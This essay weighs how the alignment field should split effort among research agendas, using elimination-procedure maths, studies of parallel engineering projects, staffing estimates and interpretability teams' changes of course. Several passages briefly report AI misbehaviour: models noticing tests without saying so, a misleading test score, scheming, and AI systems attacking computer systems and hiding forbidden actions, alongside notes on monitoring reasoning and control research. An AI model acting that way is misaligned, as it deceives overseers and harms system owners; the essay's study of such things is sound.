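Suppose the field starts with eight agendas and drops half of those remaining at each of three reviews. If the best agenda has a 90 percent chance of surviving each review, it has a 73 percent chance of being the one left at the end. If the reviews provide no information, its chance is one half each time and one in eight overall, the same as if the field had picked an agenda at random at the start.

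Suppose one agenda is slightly better than seven others, which are equally good. Its lead is as large as the typical error in judging an agenda at the first review, and errors shrink as the effort per agenda doubles. If each review uses only new evidence, the best agenda has about an 82 percent chance of surviving the first review, 88 percent the second and 92 percent the third, or about 66 percent for all three. If the errors were twice as large, its chance of surviving all three would be only about 37 percent.

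With the smaller errors, dividing the same effort equally and choosing once at the end would find the best agenda about 63 percent of the time. When the agendas are this close, most of the benefit of halving comes from the extra work on the winner.

Shahrampour, Noshad and Tarokh (2016), in *On Sequential Elimination Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, give a formula for the most that can go wrong. For eight options, where each trial is a success or a failure and every rival's success rate is lower than the best one's by Δ, the chance of ending with the wrong option is at most

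9 × e^(−*T*Δ²/192),

where *T* is the total number of trials. Halving the gap means that the field needs four times as many trials for the same guarantee. With a gap of 0.2 and the 120 trials that twenty teams might complete in three years, the formula gives 8.8. A probability can't exceed 1, so this guarantees nothing. The procedure may still do much better than its guarantee, but a field with so few trials can't rely on the mathematics to protect it from dropping the best agenda.

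Slow results can mislead a review even when there is no noise. Suppose an excellent agenda shows nothing until it has had ten researcher-years of work. In the example with annual reviews, it has had only six by the first review, so the field drops it.

Jamieson and Talwalkar work out when an early comparison is safe. If two options will end up 0.2 apart, their current results must be in the right order once each is within 0.1 of its final value. Someone who doesn't know how quickly results approach their final values can never completely rule out an option, however poor it looks.

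*The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch* (2024) points out that halving relies on dropped options not overtaking the survivors later. That paper concerns neural networks, where researchers can check this by training the dropped options to the end. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) made a similar check on simpler machine learning methods, tracking how the performance of 28 methods changed with more data on up to 265 datasets. About 14 percent of the curves departed significantly from steady improvement with diminishing returns. Some got worse with more data, and others improved suddenly after a long flat stretch. Halving had more trouble choosing the best method where curves crossed. Nobody has comparable curves for alignment agendas, so the share of slow starters could be lower or much higher.

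One remedy is to start with fewer agendas. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) recommends starting with many options if their quality shows early and with few if it shows late. In the example, four agendas with 12 researchers each would all pass the required ten researcher-years before the first annual review, but the field would never try the other four. When nobody knows how soon quality shows, the Hyperband algorithm runs halving several times, starting from many options in some runs and few in others. That works well when a run takes hours on a computer, but a field could copy it only roughly, for instance by exempting one or two slow agendas from the first review.

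Delay also limits how many reviews are possible. In *Best arm identification in multi-armed bandits with delayed feedback*, Grover, Markov and colleagues (2018) looked for the best way to charge a battery quickly without shortening its life, a problem in which each full test takes a long time. In general, their guarantee on the time needed grows in proportion to the longest delay. Using early signs, such as a battery's temperature and remaining capacity, saved an average of 15.6 percent of the time in the battery problem and 80.8 percent in a software-tuning problem.

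Those early signs can be biased, but Grover and colleagues can estimate the bias by comparing them with the final results of completed tests. Alignment researchers have many early signs but no final results yet. They can partly make up for this by checking whether methods that worked on one generation of models still work on the next.

### Why people hold on to a favourite

Even when the news is clear and arrives in time, people may not act on it. In *Solving Strategies in Parallel Research and Development*, Allen (1965) studied how engineers gave up on an approach, using three sets of projects in which a US government agency had paid two or more laboratories to work on the same problem. The laboratories had to design a large antenna for tracking spacecraft, a vehicle to explore the Moon, and a way to transfer signals between beams of light. Together, the projects contained 20 smaller problems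 that a pair of laboratories had both tackled.

Every week, the lead engineer on each problem estimated the probability that each approach would finally be adopted. In 31 cases, the engineers eventually rejected an approach that had once been the favourite. Its probability took six or seven weeks on average to fall to zero after a new idea appeared or an existing rival caught up. The longer an approach had been the favourite, the longer the engineers took to reject it (correlation 0.54).

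This could be sensible, because an approach that has led for months may have more evidence behind it and so should take more to overturn. But then we would also expect engineers to take longer over approaches they had rated very highly, and Allen found almost no correlation (0.03) between the rating and the time taken.

Allen attributes the delay more to design dependencies than to pride, since the engineers could also take credit for the replacement. As a design develops, other parts come to depend on it, so changing a spacecraft's power supply means changing its instruments, which means changing something else. Engineers sometimes ignored bad news at first, or worked hard to fix a flaw that an equally experienced outsider might have thought hopeless. An AI company that has built its training, tests and monitoring around one alignment method could easily end up in the same position.

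This is evidence against a common defence of concentrating effort, that the field can always switch later. A field that has put all its effort into one agenda for two years has had that long to become attached to it. If reviews were four months apart, a seven-week delay would take up about 40 percent of the time between them. But the engineers did eventually switch, and the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from goals they used to put first.

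Another of Allen's findings seems to favour concentrating. On eight of the 20 problems, the agency's technical staff judged one laboratory's solution better than the other's:

| | Better solutions | Worse solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches considered in all | 2.88 | 4.37 |
| Considered from the start | 2.38 | 2.63 |
| Added later | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| Share of the time spent weighing exactly two | 81% | 58% |

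Most of the difference comes from approaches that engineers added later, usually when their favourite ran into trouble. The extra approaches were therefore probably a result of poor early choices rather than the cause of poor solutions. The better groups also started with more than two approaches on average and spent most of their time comparing two, which supports keeping one serious rival to the favourite more than it supports having none.

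The sample is small, and an earlier study by Allen and a colleague suggested the opposite. Among teams competing for contracts, those with successful solutions had considered an average of 2.13 approaches, compared with 1.71 for those with unsuccessful solutions. Considering more options may help most at the proposal stage, when examining another one takes few resources.

Four fifths of the approaches the engineers adopted had been on their list from the beginning. Approaches from the original list succeeded 39.5 percent of the time, compared with about 15 percent for later additions, which had less time and were often added when a project was already in difficulty. If alignment research is similar, a field that waits for its favoured agenda to fail before looking for alternatives will probably find them too late.

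The antenna project shows how keeping an alternative open changes how people respond to news. Both laboratories favoured the same reflector design early on. One then tested it in a wind tunnel and found that the wind would twist it much more than expected from the agency's figures. When the agency relaxed its electrical requirements, that laboratory began to take a rival design seriously. The other laboratory received the same news but had not discovered the favourite's weakness, and its estimate for the rival did not change. New weather data later lowered the wind requirement by 20 percent, and both laboratories chose the original favourite. The first had spent a good deal of time on a rival it didn't use, which is normal when keeping an option open.

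### What to settle before the review

Since people find it hard to give up a favourite once they are attached to it, they should agree on some things while they can still be fairly neutral:

- the result that would count against the favourite;
- the date by which they need that result;
- who decides;
- which people and skills to keep on the alternatives until then.

Each review must use a test whose result would be different if the favoured agenda were failing. For example, a company that monitors its models by reading their written reasoning could decide to move staff to AI control research if a new model solves more than 30 percent of a fixed set of hard problems without writing out its reasoning. The 30 percent figure is invented, but setting a threshold makes it harder to explain away each new decline in how much models rely on written reasoning. If the company judges a method by how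 a model behaves, the test should also check whether the model has noticed that it is being tested.

A threshold can also be too strict. In the four-year example, suppose the review wrongly rejects a working favourite one time in ten, and the field abandons it permanently. The chance of success falls from 0.62 to 0.59 with a backup, and from 0.55 to just over 0.50 without one, so the backup also gives some protection against a mistaken review. When a result is close to the threshold, repeating the test may be better than switching immediately.

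The field can set a review date by counting back from when it needs a method. At Los Alamos, about 15 months passed between the first unfavorable measurement of reactor-made plutonium and the successful test of an implosion bomb, even though a group was already working on implosion as a backup. If a backup alignment method also needed 15 months and the deadline might be three years away, the result that decides whether to switch would have to arrive within 21 months.

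Frequent reviews may not help. Abernathy (1971), in *Some issues concerning the effectiveness of parallel strategies in R&D projects*, examined 21 projects and found that a fairly slow rate of learning best explained the choices people made and how they turned out. If alignment teams learn at a similar pace, monthly reviews will mostly pick up noise. It is probably better to hold a review when a much stronger model is released than on a fixed date, because teams can then test whether their methods still work on the new model.

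The person who decides whether to switch should not be the one leading work on the favourite. Allen's estimates came from the lead engineers, who were slow to give up. The study didn't test whether outsiders would have decided faster, but they would have had less to redesign. Whoever decides also needs the authority to reassign people. Oppenheimer could reorganise Los Alamos quickly because he ran it, while a reviewer who can only recommend a switch may have to wait for the favourite's supporters to agree.

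An alternative can sometimes be maintained with less than a fifth of the effort. According to Lenfle, the small implosion group's experiments and suggestions from the mathematician John von Neumann had produced important findings by the time Los Alamos needed them. Even without an active team, a field can preserve working code, a record of what failed and why, and a few people who could train others. If that raised the chance of a successful restart from 0.1 to 0.2, full concentration in the four-year example would have a 0.60 chance of success instead of 0.55, which is most of the benefit of the backup for much less effort.

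## Choosing as one researcher, one laboratory or a whole field

Nobody can reassign researchers across the whole alignment field the way Oppenheimer could at Los Alamos. Researchers choose their own jobs, companies direct their own teams, and funders decide which applications to support, so no single reader can concentrate the field's effort. Each can redirect only part of it, and the best way to do so depends on what everyone else is doing.

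### What one more researcher adds

Almost every individual researcher should specialise, whatever their timelines. If each agenda takes six months to learn and three years are left, a researcher who works on three agendas spends half that time learning, compared with a sixth for someone who works on one. But a field of specialists can cover dozens of agendas, so how many people should work on each one is a separate question.

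The time needed to learn a new agenda also gives established researchers a reason to stay with their current one. If switching takes *r* of the *T* years left, work on the new agenda has to be *T*/(*T* − *r*) times as valuable per year as work on the old one. For a six-month switch, that is 1.05 times with ten years left and 1.33 times with two. Shorter timelines therefore make it harder to justify leaving a less popular agenda for the favourite. This doesn't apply to newcomers, who have to spend time learning whichever agenda they choose.

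A newcomer should consider which agenda would gain most from one more researcher. In the earlier search-theory example, agenda A had twice the promise of B. Suppose the 2.08 units of effort in that example are the work of 100 researchers. If they all join A, the last one adds only a quarter of what they would have added on B. If they instead choose one at a time, each joining the agenda where they would add most, they reach the best split, about 67 on A and 33 on B, without anyone directing them.

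At that point, one more person would add the same value on either agenda, so they should choose based on their skills. Someone who would be twice as productive on B should join B, even though A is twice as likely to work.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team also recommends choosing problems by comparative advantage. Its example is the project that exposed Claude Sonnet 4.5's misleading test score. Better training data often solves such problems, but tests realistic enough that a model won't recognise them are very hard to write. Interpretability researchers were well suited to the project because they were used to altering a network's internal signals, although the work needed only a partial understanding of the model.

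Choosing the agenda where one more person would add the most can go wrong if everyone does it at once. If 90 researchers work on A and ten on B, the next person would add about 2.6 times as much on B as on A. But if all 90 move to B, the field's chance of success falls from 0.38 to 0.18. To avoid this, they have to move a few at a time or know one another's plans.

Career incentives can also draw researchers to the most promising agenda. Adding people to an agenda doesn't make it less likely to succeed, so anyone who mainly wants to have worked on the winning method would do best to pick the most promising one, however crowded it is.

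### What laboratories and funders can do

An AI company can study its own models before anyone else has access to them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic used in this way. One copy of a model learns to describe the model's internal activity in words, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the activity from that description. Training does not directly reward truthful descriptions, but the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

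During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool found cases where the model believed it was being tested and didn't say so. The researchers checked the audit's findings with other methods. Outsiders could not have done this audit before the release, but they can improve the tool, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the training code and trained versions for popular open models. It makes sense for a company to concentrate on work that only it can do and leave other directions to outsiders.

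Each company also has to align its own models, so several will work on similar near-term methods even if the field would benefit from more variety. Some of this duplication is useful, because a method that works at one company doesn't help if another company builds transformative AI without it.

A company's leaders may also have limited control over what researchers study. Arb Research quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that he very rarely gets to have anybody work on anything, because researchers work on what they want. A company's research plan may therefore partly reflect what its staff had already chosen to study.

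Funders have more freedom to correct an imbalance. Suppose companies have put 70 researchers on A, and a funder can pay for another 30. Since the best split is about 67 to 33, the funder should put all 30 on B, even if it agrees that A is twice as promising. Someone who saw only the funder's grants would think it was betting against A.

But a large funder's mistakes can affect many agendas at once. Arb Research's review lists Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as a funder of at least 15 agendas, and Coefficient Giving also paid for the review. If its staff misjudge something basic about how AI will develop, many of those agendas could suffer. Having several funders with different views would reduce that risk.

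### When agreement is evidence

Someone who favours concentrating effort could reply that if many capable teams independently choose A, they probably have good reasons, so others should raise their estimate of A's promise.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong this evidence can be. If each team picks the better of two agendas 70 percent of the time, agenda A has a 0.70 chance of being better when one team chooses it, 0.84 when two independent teams do, and nearly 0.99 when five do.

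Teams usually know what others have chosen, though. A third team whose own evidence favours B, but which has seen two equally reliable teams choose A, should reasonably choose A as well. Every later team is then in the same position. Economists call this an information cascade. A hundred teams might agree because of what the first two knew, with a 16 percent chance that they are all wrong. It would help if teams published their own evidence before learning what the others had decided.

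Google DeepMind and Anthropic both moved away from complete reverse-engineering, and their decisions were partly independent. Google DeepMind credits other researchers with helping it reach its conclusions, and its main example, the Sonnet 4.5 project, came from Lindsey's team at Anthropic. Neel Nanda also began *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with that example. Together, the two decisions are stronger evidence than either alone, but weaker than if the two teams had reached the same view separately.

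Even strong agreement about which agenda is most promising may not justify everyone working on it. If that agreement raised A's promise from 0.4 to 0.6 and B's stayed at 0.2, the best split of the 100 researchers would change from 67 on A and 33 on B to about 76 and 24.

Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into understandable parts, are an example of what can happen when many teams choose the same tool. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on them and thinks it progressed much more slowly than it could have because it measured the wrong things. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built with sparse autoencoders would work better on unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false. In the Sonnet 4.5 project, sparse autoencoders did no better than a signal that researchers derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

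The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering unexpected things inside a model, but it cut back its work on them because they didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's level of investment. Arb Research estimated that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time people were still working on sparse autoencoders and related methods in the year to November 2025, and it listed roughly everyone as a funder.

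### Where the researchers are

Arb Research's review covers about 70 agendas and gives rough staffing estimates for most of them. Four of the five agendas described at the start appear below, beside the rank that O'Brien and colleagues' expert survey gave the closest of its 76 sub-areas:

| Agenda | Estimated full-time researchers, 2025 | Rank in the expert survey |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | more than 500 | 69 |
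| Reverse-engineering networks | 100–200 | 60 |
| Unlearning | 10–50 | 67 |
| Control | 5–50 | 15 |

The two agendas with the most people rank low, but that doesn't prove that too many people work on them. The survey's scores depend partly on what extra money would achieve, which should be less where hundreds of people already work. Iterative alignment is also part of how companies turn a trained network into a product. They would employ many of those people even if nobody worried about transformative AI, so the number of people working on it is weak evidence that short timelines caused the concentration. Unlearning's low rank is harder to explain by crowding, since few people work on it.

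Some of the agendas that might fail for different reasons are tiny. Scientist AI, the only technique in Dung and Mai's comparison that avoids a weakness the other six share, had one to ten researchers. The project to copy the brain circuits behind human social instincts had one to five. To get a backup that doesn't rely on the usual assumptions, the field would have to start from very small teams.

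The estimates are often too rough to show a funder where the next person would add most. Control might have had five people or 50 working on it. If 50 people supply one unit of effort on the search-theory curve, the next person would contribute 90 percent as much as the first after five people, and 37 percent as much after 50.

Adding up the estimates is also misleading, because the same person can appear in several entries. The 14 interpretability entries total roughly 380 to 930 people, but two of them, for "pragmatic" and "other" interpretability, list the same ten names and the same estimate of 30 to 60 people.

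The number of listed works is no better as a measure of the field's growth. It rose from about 300 in 2024 to about 800 in 2025, while Arb Research estimates that the field grows by around 20 percent a year. Most of the increase must have come from a more thorough search and changes in what the list includes.

Arb Research warns that its staff are not specialists in most of these agendas and spent only about two hours on each entry. They used only public information and mainly found work that was already easy to describe in a paper. The review therefore probably misses early theoretical work, which makes the field look more concentrated than it is. It also misses unpublished work at companies, which could have the opposite effect. Policy work and funding figures are left out too.

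Some mistakes came from the software that helped to compile it. A reader at AE Studio pointed out that all three works listed in the company's entry had invented titles, although the links led to real papers. The reader also said that the listed criticism did not seem to exist. Arb Research has since corrected the entry, but the reader didn't know how many others had the same problem.

Moving people between safety agendas also involves only a small part of an AI company's staff. According to Arb Research, safety teams made up less than 5 percent of staff at each of the five large companies it compared. Each company could double its safety staff by reassigning fewer than one in 20 employees, which would let it strengthen its favourite agenda without dropping the others.

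### Two interpretability teams change course

Organisations sometimes explain why they changed direction. Their explanations are good evidence of how they reason, but weak evidence that they chose correctly, because nobody can observe what would have happened if they hadn't changed.

Anthropic's interpretability team no longer focuses mainly on reverse-engineering networks completely, partly because this has proved difficult. Lindsey says the team now concentrates on monitoring for misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does some basic research on how models think and how their training carries over to new situations.

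Lindsey's reasons concern today's models. He argues that monitoring written reasoning is becoming less reliable, and that Claude and other AI systems have already attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and the interpretability team has the tools to investigate this. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

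The team's 18-month test limits how long research may take to become useful, and is not a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. In the earlier example with 2, 6 or 20 years left, an 18-month project would finish in time in every case. But the limit would exclude a five-year project, even one several times as valuable. One team can reasonably exclude such projects if other teams pursue them. If every team adopted the limit, nobody would be working on methods that could become useful in time only in the two longer cases, which together have a 70 percent chance in that example.

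Google DeepMind's team also prefers quick results but allows up to about ten years for them. It says this preference doesn't depend only on timelines, because research with frequent feedback makes faster progress even if AGI is 20 years away.

Most of the team's other reasons have little to do with a deadline. Existing interpretability tools worked poorly on large models that reason at length or act as agents. Models had started to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as scheming and noticing when they are being tested. Researchers had also become better at training models to misbehave, which gives them a known answer to check their methods against. The decision mostly reflects a change in how promising the team found each approach. It is therefore better evidence for working on problems with quick feedback than for the claim that short timelines require doing so.

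Other researchers have become more optimistic about the approach that both teams have moved away from. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread some of its main evidence that networks are tangled. The usual explanation for the tangling, called superposition, was that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Sparse autoencoders were meant to separate those concepts.

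In the last layer of InceptionV1, an image model that early interpretability researchers studied closely, almost no neurons were easy to understand. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, blames weak tools and problems with the model's design. Ordinary design improvements made 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons easy to understand, with no change in the model's size or training data. He also reports that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

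Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and understanding each neuron doesn't guarantee being able to predict what the whole network will do over a long task. But if he is right, two leading teams moved away from an agenda shortly before its prospects improved. Each may still have made a sensible choice with the evidence it had. When teams leave an approach too early, the field loses less if someone else is still working on it, as Goodfire is.

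### Two responses to a short deadline

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it set a four-year deadline for solving the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The company thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research at a roughly human level, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up that system's work.

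The plan concentrated on one goal, but the team pursued it through several lines of research, including scalable oversight, interpretability and deliberately training misaligned models to test whether its methods would detect them. A field could do the same by agreeing on its first goal and trying several ways to reach it.

The team lasted less than a year. OpenAI dissolved it after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike said that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. In late 2025, Arb Research found no named successor to the team at OpenAI and no public alignment agenda. The team's end is little evidence of whether its technical plan would have worked, but it shows that an agenda can lose its people and computing power for reasons unrelated to its results. A backup inside the same company could lose its support at the same time. Work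 on the idea continued at Anthropic, where Leike now leads a team and researchers have since built the AI alignment researchers described earlier.

The company AE Studio had hoped to contribute to AI safety mainly through brain-computer interfaces. When its timelines shortened, it broadened its search and began working directly on alignment, looking for promising ideas that few others were pursuing.

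According to Arb Research, AE Studio had about 15 people on this work in 2025. It built prototypes and lent engineers to theorists. It particularly wanted methods that would make a model both safer and more capable, since companies would have a commercial reason to adopt them. One project tried to make models more honest by reducing the difference between how a model represents itself and how it represents others.

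OpenAI and AE Studio both cited limited time, but OpenAI made a large bet on a single goal while AE Studio tried several neglected ideas. Their sizes help explain the difference. A team of fifteen would add little to an agenda that already has hundreds of people working on it, but it might be the first to test a neglected idea properly. A large company has enough people and computing power for projects that a small one could not attempt.

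### Choosing breadth on purpose

Kidd, who worried about newcomers dropping everything because of short timelines, helps to run MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors. MATS says it aims for a "diverse portfolio" of research. Each participant specialises under a mentor, while the programme covers many agendas.

A training programme has reason to cover several agendas because it has to choose subjects before anyone knows which skills will be in demand. Training everyone for the currently favoured agenda could leave graduates poorly prepared if the evidence changed. But a programme can only cover agendas for which it can find mentors. Large agendas have more experienced researchers, so a programme that accepted the most qualified mentors would tend to reproduce the field's existing distribution of effort.

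The UK AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million for research grants of up to £1 million each, enough for at least 15 projects. The topics ranged from interpretability and control to cryptography, game theory, learning theory, computational complexity and cognitive science.

Many of the people who can work on those topics have never worked on alignment. A complexity theorist who would not have joined an AI company's training team can start a new line of research without taking anyone away from the favoured agenda. Moving an experienced interpretability researcher to the same project would take much more away from existing alignment work. Anthropic helped fund a wide range of outside research as a backer of the Alignment Project, and its own interpretability team later moved towards work that would be useful within 18 months.
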